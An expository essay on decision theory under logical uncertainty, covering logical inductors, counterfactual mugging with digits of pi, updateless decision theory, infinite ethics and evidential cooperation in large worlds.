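The market may never become certain of a true generalisation, even if it becomes certain of every instance. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true but the axioms can't prove it, each instance will eventually cost $1, but the price of the conjecture will stay below $1 forever. Certainty in such cases would be a natural goal, but Garrabrant and colleagues give it up because, they note, no computable method can both achieve it for all true generalisations and have coherent beliefs in the limit.

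Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it wastes computation. It prices sentences whether or not they matter to anyone, so it leaves out Savage's question of whether a computation is worth the resources it uses. Most of its good properties appear only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues add that how it updates its beliefs isn't very transparent.

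The theory's reliance on the long run is a problem because a logical inductor remains one even if we change its prices on any finite number of days. A finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits, so a market could price a bet on 7 at 99 cents for the first trillion days and still meet the criterion. The theory explains why good reasoning approaches a price of 10 cents, but like Hacking's repair, it doesn't strictly forbid paying 99 cents for the bet today.

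In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) argues that theories that treat computability as a constraint on rational belief in general can describe more realistic agents without becoming too narrow. He also proves that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures. This result appears to concern measures that satisfy the addition rule for two possibilities but not for an endless list of them. Giving every whole number the same chance requires such a measure, so solving the problem of infinite collections that way would mean relying on probabilities no computer could work out.

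### From prices to choices

An agent that used a logical inductor's prices to choose the option with the highest expected value would never find out what the options it rejected would have yielded. If it underestimated an option, it might never choose that option and so never discover the mistake.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Each day, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory replaces traders with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

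The theory counts an agent as rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must repeatedly test it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it predicted.

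Suppose the agent can take either 9 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the day's remote digit of pi is a 7. Suppose also that it always takes the 9 cents and expects to earn 9 cents, while a hypothesis recommends the ticket every day and predicts earnings of 9.5 cents. Since this is more than the agent expects, it has to test the hypothesis, and in the tests the ticket pays about 10 cents on average. This is more than the hypothesis predicted, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must raise its own estimate to at least 9.5 cents. But the agent can't earn that much by taking the 9 cents, and it mustn't overestimate its earnings, so it has to take the ticket on nearly all days. If the sure payment were 11 cents, the agent would learn to take the payment instead.

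An auction is one way to build such an agent. Each hypothesis has some money and bids for the right to make the day's decision. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn lose their money, and the rest can keep bidding. Every hypothesis also receives new money over time, so it gets further chances. The winning bid serves as the agent's estimate of the reward.

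The theory can also handle choices whose results depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent wouldn't take it, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would regret either choice, because if it took the 50 cents it would know that the other option was worth $1, and if it took the other option it would know that it was getting nothing. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agent judges a hypothesis only by what happens when it follows that hypothesis's advice. Whenever it tries the second option it gets nothing, so it learns to take the 50 cents.

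They apply this to games that several such agents play repeatedly, and prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies the agents can settle on. Many outcomes are possible, including some in which the agents cooperate, and the definition of rationality alone doesn't determine which one occurs.

This answers Savage more directly than the market did, because the agent learns what to do without needing a coherent probability for the digit. But the agent has to make many choices and see the reward for each, and the rewards must have a known upper limit. A decision about human extinction meets none of these conditions. Nobody can test the options repeatedly, and the benefits of survival could arrive billions of years later. An agent that satisfied the theory could still make any choice in a single decision of that kind.

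## Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin

Someone who calculates a digit of pi before betting on it loses nothing except the effort of calculating. But in counterfactual mugging, a problem about a predictor and a coin, knowing how the coin landed seems to leave people worse off. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, it is unclear whether they should act on all the mathematics they know.

### The ordinary version

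Omega is honest and predicts people's choices perfectly. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after tails. You had never heard of this game and will never play it again. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is often wrong, as long as it is right about payers and refusers equally often and more than 50.5 per cent of the time. But once you have seen tails, paying leaves you $100 worse off than refusing.

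An agent using updateless decision theory ignores the second comparison. It still follows the policy that was best under its prior, which gave heads and tails equal weight, so it pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* compares this to being all your copies at once.

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay, according to an article on the forum LessWrong. A causal theorist argues that paying can't change how the coin landed. An evidential theorist who already knows it landed tails sees paying as evidence only of being $100 poorer. Both would commit to paying before the toss if they could, so the dispute is about people who had no chance to commit.

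In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski distinguishes this problem from cases in which updateless reasoning benefits the decider. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem gets the million herself. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a version of her who saw heads, and who she no longer believes exists. Whether paying is worthwhile therefore depends entirely on the prior.

Repeating the offer strengthens the case for paying only if each offer uses a new toss. With a new toss every week, a payer can expect to gain 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 in a year. But Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an Omega that returns every week and asks again on the basis of the same toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so the calculation that favoured paying the first time favours it every time. After a year, the payer has lost $5,200 and never had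 a chance of winning anything. Repetition also doesn't help to justify a single payment to someone who already knows the result.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaces the coin toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells you the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid in the even case. Before you knew the digit, you would have given each case a probability of one half, so the policy of paying was again worth $4,950.

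Nesov wants to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth couldn't have been different. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if the universe is deterministic, the coin couldn't have landed differently either. The two cases still differ, because a world where the coin landed the other way is logically consistent, while a world where the digit has the other parity is not.

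Your program also seems able to cheat by computing the digit. Suppose it pays if the digit is odd and refuses if it is even. Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so you never pay. When the digit is odd, as the 10,001st is, Omega predicts your program by running it, sees that it pays, and gives you $10,000.

Nesov prevents this by having Omega calculate what you would do if the digit were even. Omega finds where your program tests whether the digit is odd and replaces the answer with "no". The edited program refuses, so you don't get the $10,000. Nesov thinks we do the same to our own beliefs when we imagine a coin landing differently.

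### If an odd digit were even

In the discussion of Nesov's post, Wei Dai asked how Omega would compute what you would do if 0 were odd, if it used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer even for the digit, because the result depends on arbitrary details of how Omega edits your program. If you knew those details and the prize were large enough, you would rewrite your program so that Omega's edit produced the result you wanted. Every decision procedure would therefore choose to rewrite itself in some game of this kind.

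Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 30 + 8 = 38. A computer working in binary doesn't need to compute 3 × 3 as a separate step, so it could still get 39. The answer therefore depends on both the false assumption and the method of calculation.

Nesov replied that a digit of pi is easier to isolate than the parity of 0 or 1. Everything your program knows about the digit comes from one calculation, so Omega can change the result and see what follows. Far more of your beliefs depend on whether 1 is even, so changing that fact would be harder and less intuitive. This is a reasonable defence of the original example, but it means the problem becomes less clear as the fact becomes more familiar.

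The agent faces this difficulty too. A deterministic program that will refuse can't pay without violating a mathematical fact about its own output, yet it has to evaluate what would happen if it paid. A claim about what would follow if such a fact were different is called a logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory of these claims exists.

Ordinary conditional probability doesn't supply one, because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Adding a little uncertainty can make matters worse. In one example, an agent takes the best available act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes this act, it must be damaged and should pay to be reset, so the best act looks bad for a reason unrelated to its effects.

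Dai noted that the problem becomes well defined when Omega asks what you would do if someone *told* you the digit was even. Omega can run your program with that message as input. However, you might check the digit yourself and discover that the message was false.

Alternatively, Omega could edit the calculation so that it returns the wrong result. Dai suggested that you would then be uncertain about your own program. If your calculation returns "even", the digit may be even, or it may be odd and you may be the edited copy in Omega's model. You can't tell which, so you have a reason to pay, even if you are sure the digit could only ever have had one value. This argument works only if the model is detailed enough that you might be inside it, and Omega may not need such a model if it can predict you from a few simple facts about your program.

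A reply to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) proposes that Omega compare two statements, "if the digit is even, you pay" and "if the digit is even, you refuse", and rely on the one with the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, both statements are true, because a false assumption implies anything. If your program pays whenever Omega asks, the first statement has a short proof from the program's code, but proving the second requires computing the digit.

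Some digits might have very short proofs of their parity, in which case you would lose the prize through no fault of your own. One answer to this worry is that such an easy fact can't serve as a coin, because you would have known it in advance and never have wanted the deal.

### Writing a successor

The 2012 post gives an argument for paying that sets aside the question of what you should do once you know the digit. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that will play against Omega, and the system will receive whatever the program wins. The system can't yet compute the millionth digit of pi, but the program will have plenty of time to do so. The system only has to decide whether the program should pay when Omega asks. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

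A system that gives each case a probability of one half will accept the bet and write a program that pays. If the system itself would refuse to pay after computing the digit, it would want to replace itself with a program that reasons differently. To avoid this, it would have to follow a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements forever, even after proving some of them false. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes this as startling, because it seems to require accepting deals that benefit copies of yourself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

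One commenter on the post objects that mathematical discoveries differ from ordinary observations. An updateless agent can treat a coin toss as information about which possible world it is in and still care about the others, but a proof that the digit is even shows that a world where it is odd was never possible. A participant in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that updatelessness about coin tosses fits well with modal realism, the view that every possible world is real, because the version of you who saw heads then exists and receives the money. It is unclear what view of reality would imply that a similar recipient exists in the case of the digit.

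Another response is to make plans that allow for your later refusal, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser expects to refuse after seeing tails and never makes a plan that she will abandon. A reader points out in the discussion of Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this makes her consistent over time. Dai answers that such a chooser would still turn herself into someone who pays before the toss, if she could.

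The argument about the successor gives a designer who doesn't know the digit a good reason to build a program that pays, but it doesn't show that someone who already knows the digit should pay. If the system had computed the digit before writing the program and found it even, it would have written one that refuses. Any designer able to follow the argument already knows that 2 + 2 = 4, so the argument gives them no reason to build a program that gives weight to worlds where this is false.

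### Paperclips and staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai raises the stakes and adds a second party. You are an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Omega tells you that it computed the millionth digit of pi, found it odd, and gave you control of a universe. If the digit had been even, it would have created a different universe and given control of it to an agent that wants only staples. The table shows what each universe would produce.

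| | Digit odd, you have control | Digit even, the staple maximiser has control |
|---|---|---|
| The one in control keeps it | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| The one in control hands it over | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

You check the digit, and it is odd. Then a staple maximiser arrives and asks for control, because before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed to hand it over. The agreement would have given you an expected 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, compared with 5 × 10⁹ if each of you kept control. But now that you know the digit, handing over control would get you no paperclips.

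One participant in the discussion first thought you should keep control, because both agents know the digit and can reason from it, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer in return. Dai asked what you would do if Omega described the arrangement before you could compute the digit and let you change your decision procedure. You would apparently choose one that later gives up control. The participant then noticed that learning the digit makes both agents' prospects worse whichever value it has. They changed their mind several times and finally admitted they did not know how to make such decisions.

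Another participant argued that about half of such digits are even, so an agent that always hands over control will do better across many similar cases. The reply was that in each case, the agent that keeps control gets everything available to it. Both claims are correct, but they evaluate different things. Dai asks whether someone facing a single known digit should choose as if deciding for the whole class.

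Dai compares this to two people who are building an AI system together and disagree about its goals. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, or have the system work out a bargain once it knows how easily it can achieve each goal. They will probably regret the weights if they fix them now, but if they wait, one of them may turn out to have such a strong bargaining position that the other gets little. One reader applied the same reasoning to conflicting values within a single person, who may have reason to keep those values separate until learning more of the relevant facts.

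### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In the original problem, a payer who sees tails always loses money. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and another LessWrong contributor suggested independently, removes this certain loss. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing.

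*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the parity of a digit. Omega predicts your response to an input that describes an impossible world, which avoids the question of what you would do in such a world. As with the coin, always paying earns $9,900 whatever the digit is. The post concludes that it is a mistake to consider only the branch you are in, and its author argues that you should therefore pay in the original problem too.

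That conclusion doesn't follow. One commenter objects that someone can pay here because the policy guarantees a better result in the branch she is in, and still refuse in the original problem, where it offers no such guarantee. The commenter adds that an evidential theorist may pay here anyway, if she takes her choice after heads as evidence of what she would have done after tails. But the example does show that a person who considers only the effects of the present payment can end up worse off in every case.

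Scott Garrabrant's poker game makes the original problem more realistic. Alice gets a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice plays, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. If she shows it whenever it is low, she loses nothing on low cards, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on high cards and 50 cents on average.

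If Alice has a low card, she could save 25 cents by showing it. Hiding it benefits her only in the case where she was dealt a high card, just as paying Omega benefits a person only in the case where the coin landed heads. Most poker players would find this reasoning familiar. If the card is dealt using a pseudorandom formula that neither player can predict, it becomes a mathematical coin, and Omega doesn't have to imagine impossible arithmetic.

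### Agents that search for proofs

Some researchers have tried to settle what an updateless agent would do by writing the agent as a program that searches for proofs. They call such agents modal because modal logic has a symbol that can stand for "it is provable that". According to a comment on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), the agent considers outcomes from best to worst until it can prove that some act guarantees the one it is considering.

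If the coin is ordinary and the two results have equal weight, the best total would be $10,000, from winning the prize without having to pay after tails. The agent can't prove that any act achieves this, but it can prove that paying guarantees the next best total, $9,900, so it pays.

A contributor to the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a similar model with a digit of pi. The agent looks only for short proofs, while Omega can find proofs of medium length, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof can show whether the digit is odd or even. When the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000 if it can prove the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent looks for proofs of what each act would lead to in both cases and chooses the act with the highest total.

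The agent can easily prove that paying leads to a total of $9,900. To prefer refusing, it would have to prove that Omega will reward it anyway. If it proved this and therefore refused, Omega would have a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even, and another that the agent doesn't pay. Together these would prove that the digit is odd, which contradicts the assumption that every such proof is long, so the agent pays.

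The contributor who built the model also identified its weakness. The agent doesn't know, as we do, that the digit is hard to compute. Its short proofs can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, in which case Omega would reward everyone. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused, so the model gives the desired answer without showing that the agent understands the choice.

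### Too early or too late

Demski suggests that an agent could learn from experience that certain digits are hard to compute. A logical inductor, which sets prices for mathematical sentences and improves them day by day, could do this. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), he proposes running one for a short time and using its early prices to choose a policy. That policy can then use the prices of a logical inductor that has run longer.

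For example, an agent might choose its policy on a day when it already understands Omega's offer but still prices "the millionth digit is even" at about 50 cents. It chooses to pay and sticks to this after computing the digit. If it waits too long, it already knows the digit and chooses to refuse. But if it chooses on the first day, its prices for sentences about Omega, money and its own program may be almost arbitrary, so its policy could be terrible. Demski asks whether there is a principled way to avoid "the chaos of a too-early market state" without learning the facts the agent should ignore.

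He illustrates the problem with a large pseudorandom number that may or may not be prime. Suppose it has 100 digits. Omega asks for $100 if the number is composite and would have given payers $10,000 if it were prime. The agent gradually learns more about the number, which is in fact composite:

| What the agent knows | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
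| It has 100 digits | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is also odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | 1 in 77 | +$31 |
| It is composite | 0 | −$100 |

The agent should refuse if it chooses its policy after the first or second step, pay if it chooses after the third, and refuse if it waits until the end. Each row describes a reasonable state of partial knowledge, and the problem doesn't specify which one the agent should use. Updateless decision theory avoids this choice for ordinary coins only because it assumes that the agent has a well-defined prior.

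One commenter suggested judging the deal by what Omega knew when it chose the question. This would explain why you shouldn't pay an Omega that searches for complicated falsehoods and then asks for money because they are false. Even if you can't tell that a particular statement is false, you can tell that Omega chose it for being false. Demski replied that an agent has no reason to adopt Omega's beliefs, since it wants a policy that looks good by its own prior. In his view, it shouldn't give up $10 for $1 million in a world that it always considered incredibly unlikely.

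A very early prior also brings back Pascal's mugging. If the agent hasn't yet ruled out that 2 + 2 = 5, a large enough prize promised on the condition that 2 + 2 = 5 can make paying look worthwhile. An agent that never updates its logical prior remains open to such offers, whereas ordinary learning would soon lead it to refuse them.

### Learning and commitment

Soto, who worked with Demski on a version of updateless reasoning that uses logical inductors, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the difficulty is unavoidable. Learning a fact helps an agent in situations where it needs that fact, but may stop it from cooperating with versions of itself for which the fact is different. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, the agent has already updated, and if it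 doesn't, the agent is following its original prior.

Soto thinks similar situations arise in bargaining, even if nobody meets Omega. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can be aggressive or give way, and the worst result is for both to be aggressive. A player who always gives way to an aggressive opponent invites aggression. This is a reason to commit to being aggressive before finding out, or even thinking about, what the opponent will do. But if both players reason like this, they get the worst result. He is arguing against the claim that superintelligent AI systems would avoid such conflicts because they would be updateless.

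Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they can learn anything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which facts should affect later choices, and may decide badly because it knows so little. Agents with different priors may also make incompatible commitments. Yudkowsky's reply removes the paradox of an agent that refuses to think, but it doesn't provide the prior it depends on.

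Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on its calculations but not on its observations. The agent would pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit the agent has computed. This rule never penalises clear thinking, and the commenter considered mathematical muggings too rare to worry about. An agent that expected one could still write a successor that pays. Soto doubted that we can always separate calculations from observations, and suspected that some agents would gain by not following the rule. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, someone suggested removing the distinction by treating the recognition of a mathematical fact as another experience.

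The compromise seems the most sensible option for people, who can't erase what they know about arithmetic and rarely meet anyone who can predict them in detail. But a person who follows it must accept that, before doing a calculation, she may want to bind herself to a policy she will reject afterwards.

In his 2023 post, Dai is no longer sure updateless decision theory is on the right track. It first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. He now lists logical updatelessness and logical counterfactuals among the problems that remain, and calls most of the list wide open. A researcher working on another formal approach replied that recent progress supports the intuition behind the theory but none of its old formal versions. The reply didn't change Dai's assessment much.

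Another of his puzzles is about a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal decision theorists. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which type the other player is. Suppose both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If 90 per cent of possible partners are updateless agents who cooperate and the rest defect, a cooperator gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and a causal theorist who defects gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The updateless agents do better than they would if everyone defected, but a causal theorist has no incentive to join them.

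Dai also points out that the theory assumes an agent can read its own source code. Such an agent can treat the connection between its choice and someone else's as a precise mathematical question. People cannot inspect their own minds this way, so they would need another way to judge how correlated their decisions are with those of others.

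## Influence in a universe larger than we can reach

In a large enough universe, many distant people may reason much as we do, so how closely our decisions match theirs matters a great deal. A more basic problem is that if the universe is infinite, the total amounts of good and bad in it may already be infinite, and then nothing anyone does seems to change them.

### Infinitarian paralysis

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) supposes that the universe contains infinitely many good things, each worth at least some fixed amount, and infinitely many equally serious bad things. A person can add or remove only a finite amount, and infinity plus or minus a finite number is still infinity. If the right act is the one that leads to the best total, feeding the starving is no better than committing genocide. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

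If there is any positive probability that the universe is infinite, the expected amounts of good and bad are infinite whatever one does. Using average welfare instead doesn't solve this, because changing finitely many lives can't alter an average over infinitely many. Someone facing Pascal's wager can say that they don't want heaven infinitely much, but a person who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts can't give that answer.

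The expected value of our acts may be undefined even if we ignore the total and count only their effects. According to relativity, we can affect only the region that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach, and that region probably contains finitely many people. But it would be overconfident to rule out that physics is wrong about this, and any chance of affecting infinitely many people may be enough to make the expected value undefined.

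One could instead treat the infinite possibilities as ties and let the finite ones decide. That rule favours feeding the starving over genocide, because feeding them is better if the universe is finite. However, Bostrom points out that under this rule, any difference between two acts in their chances of bringing about an infinite good overrides everything else. Raising that chance by 10⁻¹⁶ would justify destroying a million human species.

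Ignoring infinite possibilities avoids this fanaticism but distorts ordinary decisions. Suppose a research council can fund one of two groups of physicists, and the money does more good if the group's theory is true. One group studies a theory in which the universe is infinite, and its application is slightly stronger. A council that ignores infinite worlds would leave out the cases where this group is right, and so would fund the other group.

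### Comparing worlds place by place

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan compare infinite worlds by their differences. If two worlds are identical except that a child survives in one of them, the difference in value is positive in one place and zero everywhere else. The world where the child survives is therefore better, although neither world has a definite total value.

Their rule says world A is better than world B if, starting from any finite set of places, we can add places until A is ahead and A then stays ahead however many more we add. The two worlds must contain the same places. If the "places" are people, the rule is hard to apply to extinction, because preventing extinction changes who will exist.

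The rule also gives no answer when each world is better in infinitely many places. Suppose an immortal person has one of two possible lives, with these levels of welfare:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Life B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A minus B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Running total of the differences | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

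After the third day, A always has the higher running total. But if we could add the days in any order, we could keep choosing odd days and put B ahead by as much as we liked. Vallentyne and Kagan therefore propose a stronger rule for places with a natural order, such as days or regions of space. It compares totals only over unbroken stretches, and it ranks A above B.

Even a complete ranking of worlds isn't enough to decide how large a risk to take, since it doesn't measure how much better one world is than another. One way to get a number is to divide the value inside a sphere by the sphere's volume and let the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same figure wherever the sphere is centred, that figure is the world's value density. Similarly, life A averages 2.5 a day and life B averages 2. We can multiply densities by probabilities, but no individual can change the density of an infinite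 universe, because even a billion extra happy lives add nothing to an average over an infinite volume.

Hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, can represent small changes to an infinite total. If ω is the value of a world with one unit of value in each of an endless row of places, adding two units anywhere gives ω + 2, so a good deed improves the total. If one act guarantees ω + 2 and another gives ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise, the second is better when 3(1 − p) exceeds 2, that is, when p is below one third.

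These numbers depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice. Suppose the values in a row are 1, −2, 1, repeated forever, so the running total cycles through 1, −1, 0. To compare this row with a row of zeros, one has to decide which infinite sets of places count as "almost all" of them. That decision determines whether the first row is better than the row of zeros, worse, or equally good.

### Moving people without helping them

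Densities and ordered comparisons give moral importance to where people are. Bostrom uses Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each, to show the problem. At first, every third guest along the corridor is happy. The guests then swap rooms so that two in every three are happy, which is possible because there are infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy guests. The swap doubles the density of happiness without changing anyone's welfare.

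Under the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people and everybody is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good. If somebody is also better off in the first, then it is better. Each guest has the same welfare before and after the move, so the two arrangements must be equally good under this principle, and anyone who ranks them by density has to reject it.

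Ignoring location doesn't remove the conflict if one also wants to be completely indifferent to who is happy. Suppose people are numbered endlessly in both directions, and everyone with a number above zero is happy while everyone else is miserable. Making person 0 happy as well is an improvement by the Pareto principle. But the new world has the same pattern as the old one, shifted by one person, so complete indifference to who is happy implies that the two worlds are equally good.

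The contradiction arises only when infinitely many people change positions. Indifference to swaps among finitely many people is compatible with the Pareto principle, but it is too weak to rank many infinite worlds. Letting location matter somewhat seems a smaller sacrifice than treating genocide as harmless, but it is still a large one for people who turned to utilitarianism because they thought a person's position should never matter.

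### Trading away a small universe

The size of the universe can affect our priorities even if it is finite. In 2014 Wei Dai asked whether a total utilitarian should care less about our universe because it now seems too small. Current physics suggests that it can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations before life becomes impossible, though people once thought the number might be unlimited.

Dai imagines two people at a time when they thought the universe was equally likely to support 10¹²⁰ operations or at least 3↑↑↑3. Tom wants to create as much welfare as possible over the whole future, while Eve cares mainly about her own near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom expects to lose money, but he values a dollar far more in a large universe because there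 is so much more welfare to create.

The same bargain could take place within one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate. Delegates who care about astronomical waste would have given up votes in small universes for votes in large ones. We seem to live in a small universe, so the other delegates should now be in charge.

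Dai never made such a deal and still cared about astronomical waste. He asked whether he should act as if he had made the deal, as updateless decision theory might recommend. He knew of no specific argument against this, but he found the conclusion counterintuitive and wasn't sure that the theory was right or how it applied to humans.

Commenters on Dai's argument doubted that the parliament could make such deals. One suggested that the delegates should agree on how to use resources after each possible discovery instead of handing over power. Another pointed out that in a large universe, someone might be psychologically unable to make the extra sacrifices the deal required, which would leave the other side no reason to honour it. Dai replied that without any trading, a person may choose an option that is worse than some alternative according to every moral theory they take seriously.

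Tom is also too willing to trade. With 3↑↑↑3 operations at stake, he would accept nearly the same terms even if he gave the large universe a probability of one in a googol. He would then give up all his influence in any universe he was likely to live in, leaving him as vulnerable to the mugger as Pascal was.

### Richer universes

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai takes the total utilitarian's interest in large universes in the opposite direction. If our universe is disappointingly small, perhaps we can influence larger ones. He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. Many of those universes would contain simulations of ours, and some would have far more computing power than we do. Dai suggests several ways in which our choices might affect them:

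- We might find a flaw in the software or hardware that runs our simulation. There might be no designer, since a very large universe could contain such a simulation by accident.
- We might take advantage of the psychology of the beings who run it.
- Those beings might let us out because they care about us.
- They might have a use for us, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with.
- A universe with a device that solves the halting problem might ask it questions whose answers depend on what we decide.
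- Superintelligent beings might work out our decisions by reasoning, without running a step-by-step simulation of us.

Dai is concerned with the value we could create by influencing a much richer universe, whereas in Bostrom's simulation argument our descendants, or beings like them, simulate their ancestors in a universe much like ours. Dai doesn't propose that anybody try this now. A superintelligence descended from us would first decide whether it was wise and, if so, use part of our universe's resources to search for richer universes and work out what to do.

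No experiment could correct a philosophical mistake in that plan, and he thinks such a mistake could waste more than an astronomical amount of value. He concludes that civilisation should become better at philosophy. He regards advanced AI as the best opportunity for this, provided that AI systems can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

When asked whether this is another Pascal's mugging, Dai says he isn't sure. He stresses that he recommends only getting into a position to find out what to do, which is different from paying the mugger. This answer works for research that is worth doing anyway, but less well if the research competes with saving lives today, because enormous stakes in other universes would then be the reason for diverting the money.

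One critic doubted that larger universes should dominate. On some moral views, value depends on a measure and doesn't simply grow with the amount of computation. Larger universes may also be much harder to influence. Dai replied that over 80 per cent of the part of him that cares about astronomical waste would value a universe with 10 to the power of 10¹²⁰ operations at least a hundred times as much as one with 10¹²⁰. The critic put his own figure at 50 or 60 per cent. He added that even people who care mostly about other universes should probably start by preserving ours, since survivors could later trade or look for ways to exert influence. If so, Dai's argument raises the possible stakes without greatly changing what people should do this century.

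### Evidential cooperation

We might influence distant agents even if no one simulates us. Bostrom considers treating all of someone's copies in an infinite universe as a single agent, which he calls "YOU". If you save a drowning child, your copies do too, so YOU can raise the value density of the universe even though no single copy can.

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld extended this idea from copies to agents who have different values but reason in similar ways. His proposal, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same person. Both will make the same choice, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates. A distant agent who merely resembles you may also be more likely to cooperate if you do.

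Suppose there are a million agents, 10,000 of whom, including you, share your values. Each can either spend $1 on their own values or have $3 divided equally among all million agents' values, in which case 3 cents of each $3 goes to yours. Suppose your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points if they share your values and by 0.1 percentage points if they don't. The table shows the expected spending on your values that you can credit to each choice.

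| Source | Spend $1 on your own values | Divide $3 among everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Your own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The other 9,999 agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| The 990,000 agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Cooperation does better here because so many agents with other values become slightly more likely to help you. The decision depends on the ratio between the two probability shifts, since doubling both nearly doubles both totals. On these figures, cooperation is the better choice only if your choice affects agents with other values at least about a third as strongly as it affects those who share yours. Even supporters of the proposal disagree about whether that is realistic.

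The agents can benefit from cooperating even if they can't help each other directly. If A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, all three gain by adopting a general policy of helping. But they need to know what the others value. Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of the participants' values, and that we can get at least weak evidence about those values. In practice he recommends moral pluralism and ordinary cooperation, which don't require detailed knowledge of alien morality.

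The case for correlated decisions is strongest for copies of the same agent. Two people who both accept evidential decision theory may still reason very differently about what it implies, and most agents may never consider the question. A large population can make up for a small correlation, but its size is not evidence that a correlation exists.

### The evidentialist's wager

A causal decision theorist will object that none of these distant benefits are effects of our choice. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who finds this objection convincing should still usually act as evidential decision theory recommends, because she can't be certain that the theory is wrong.

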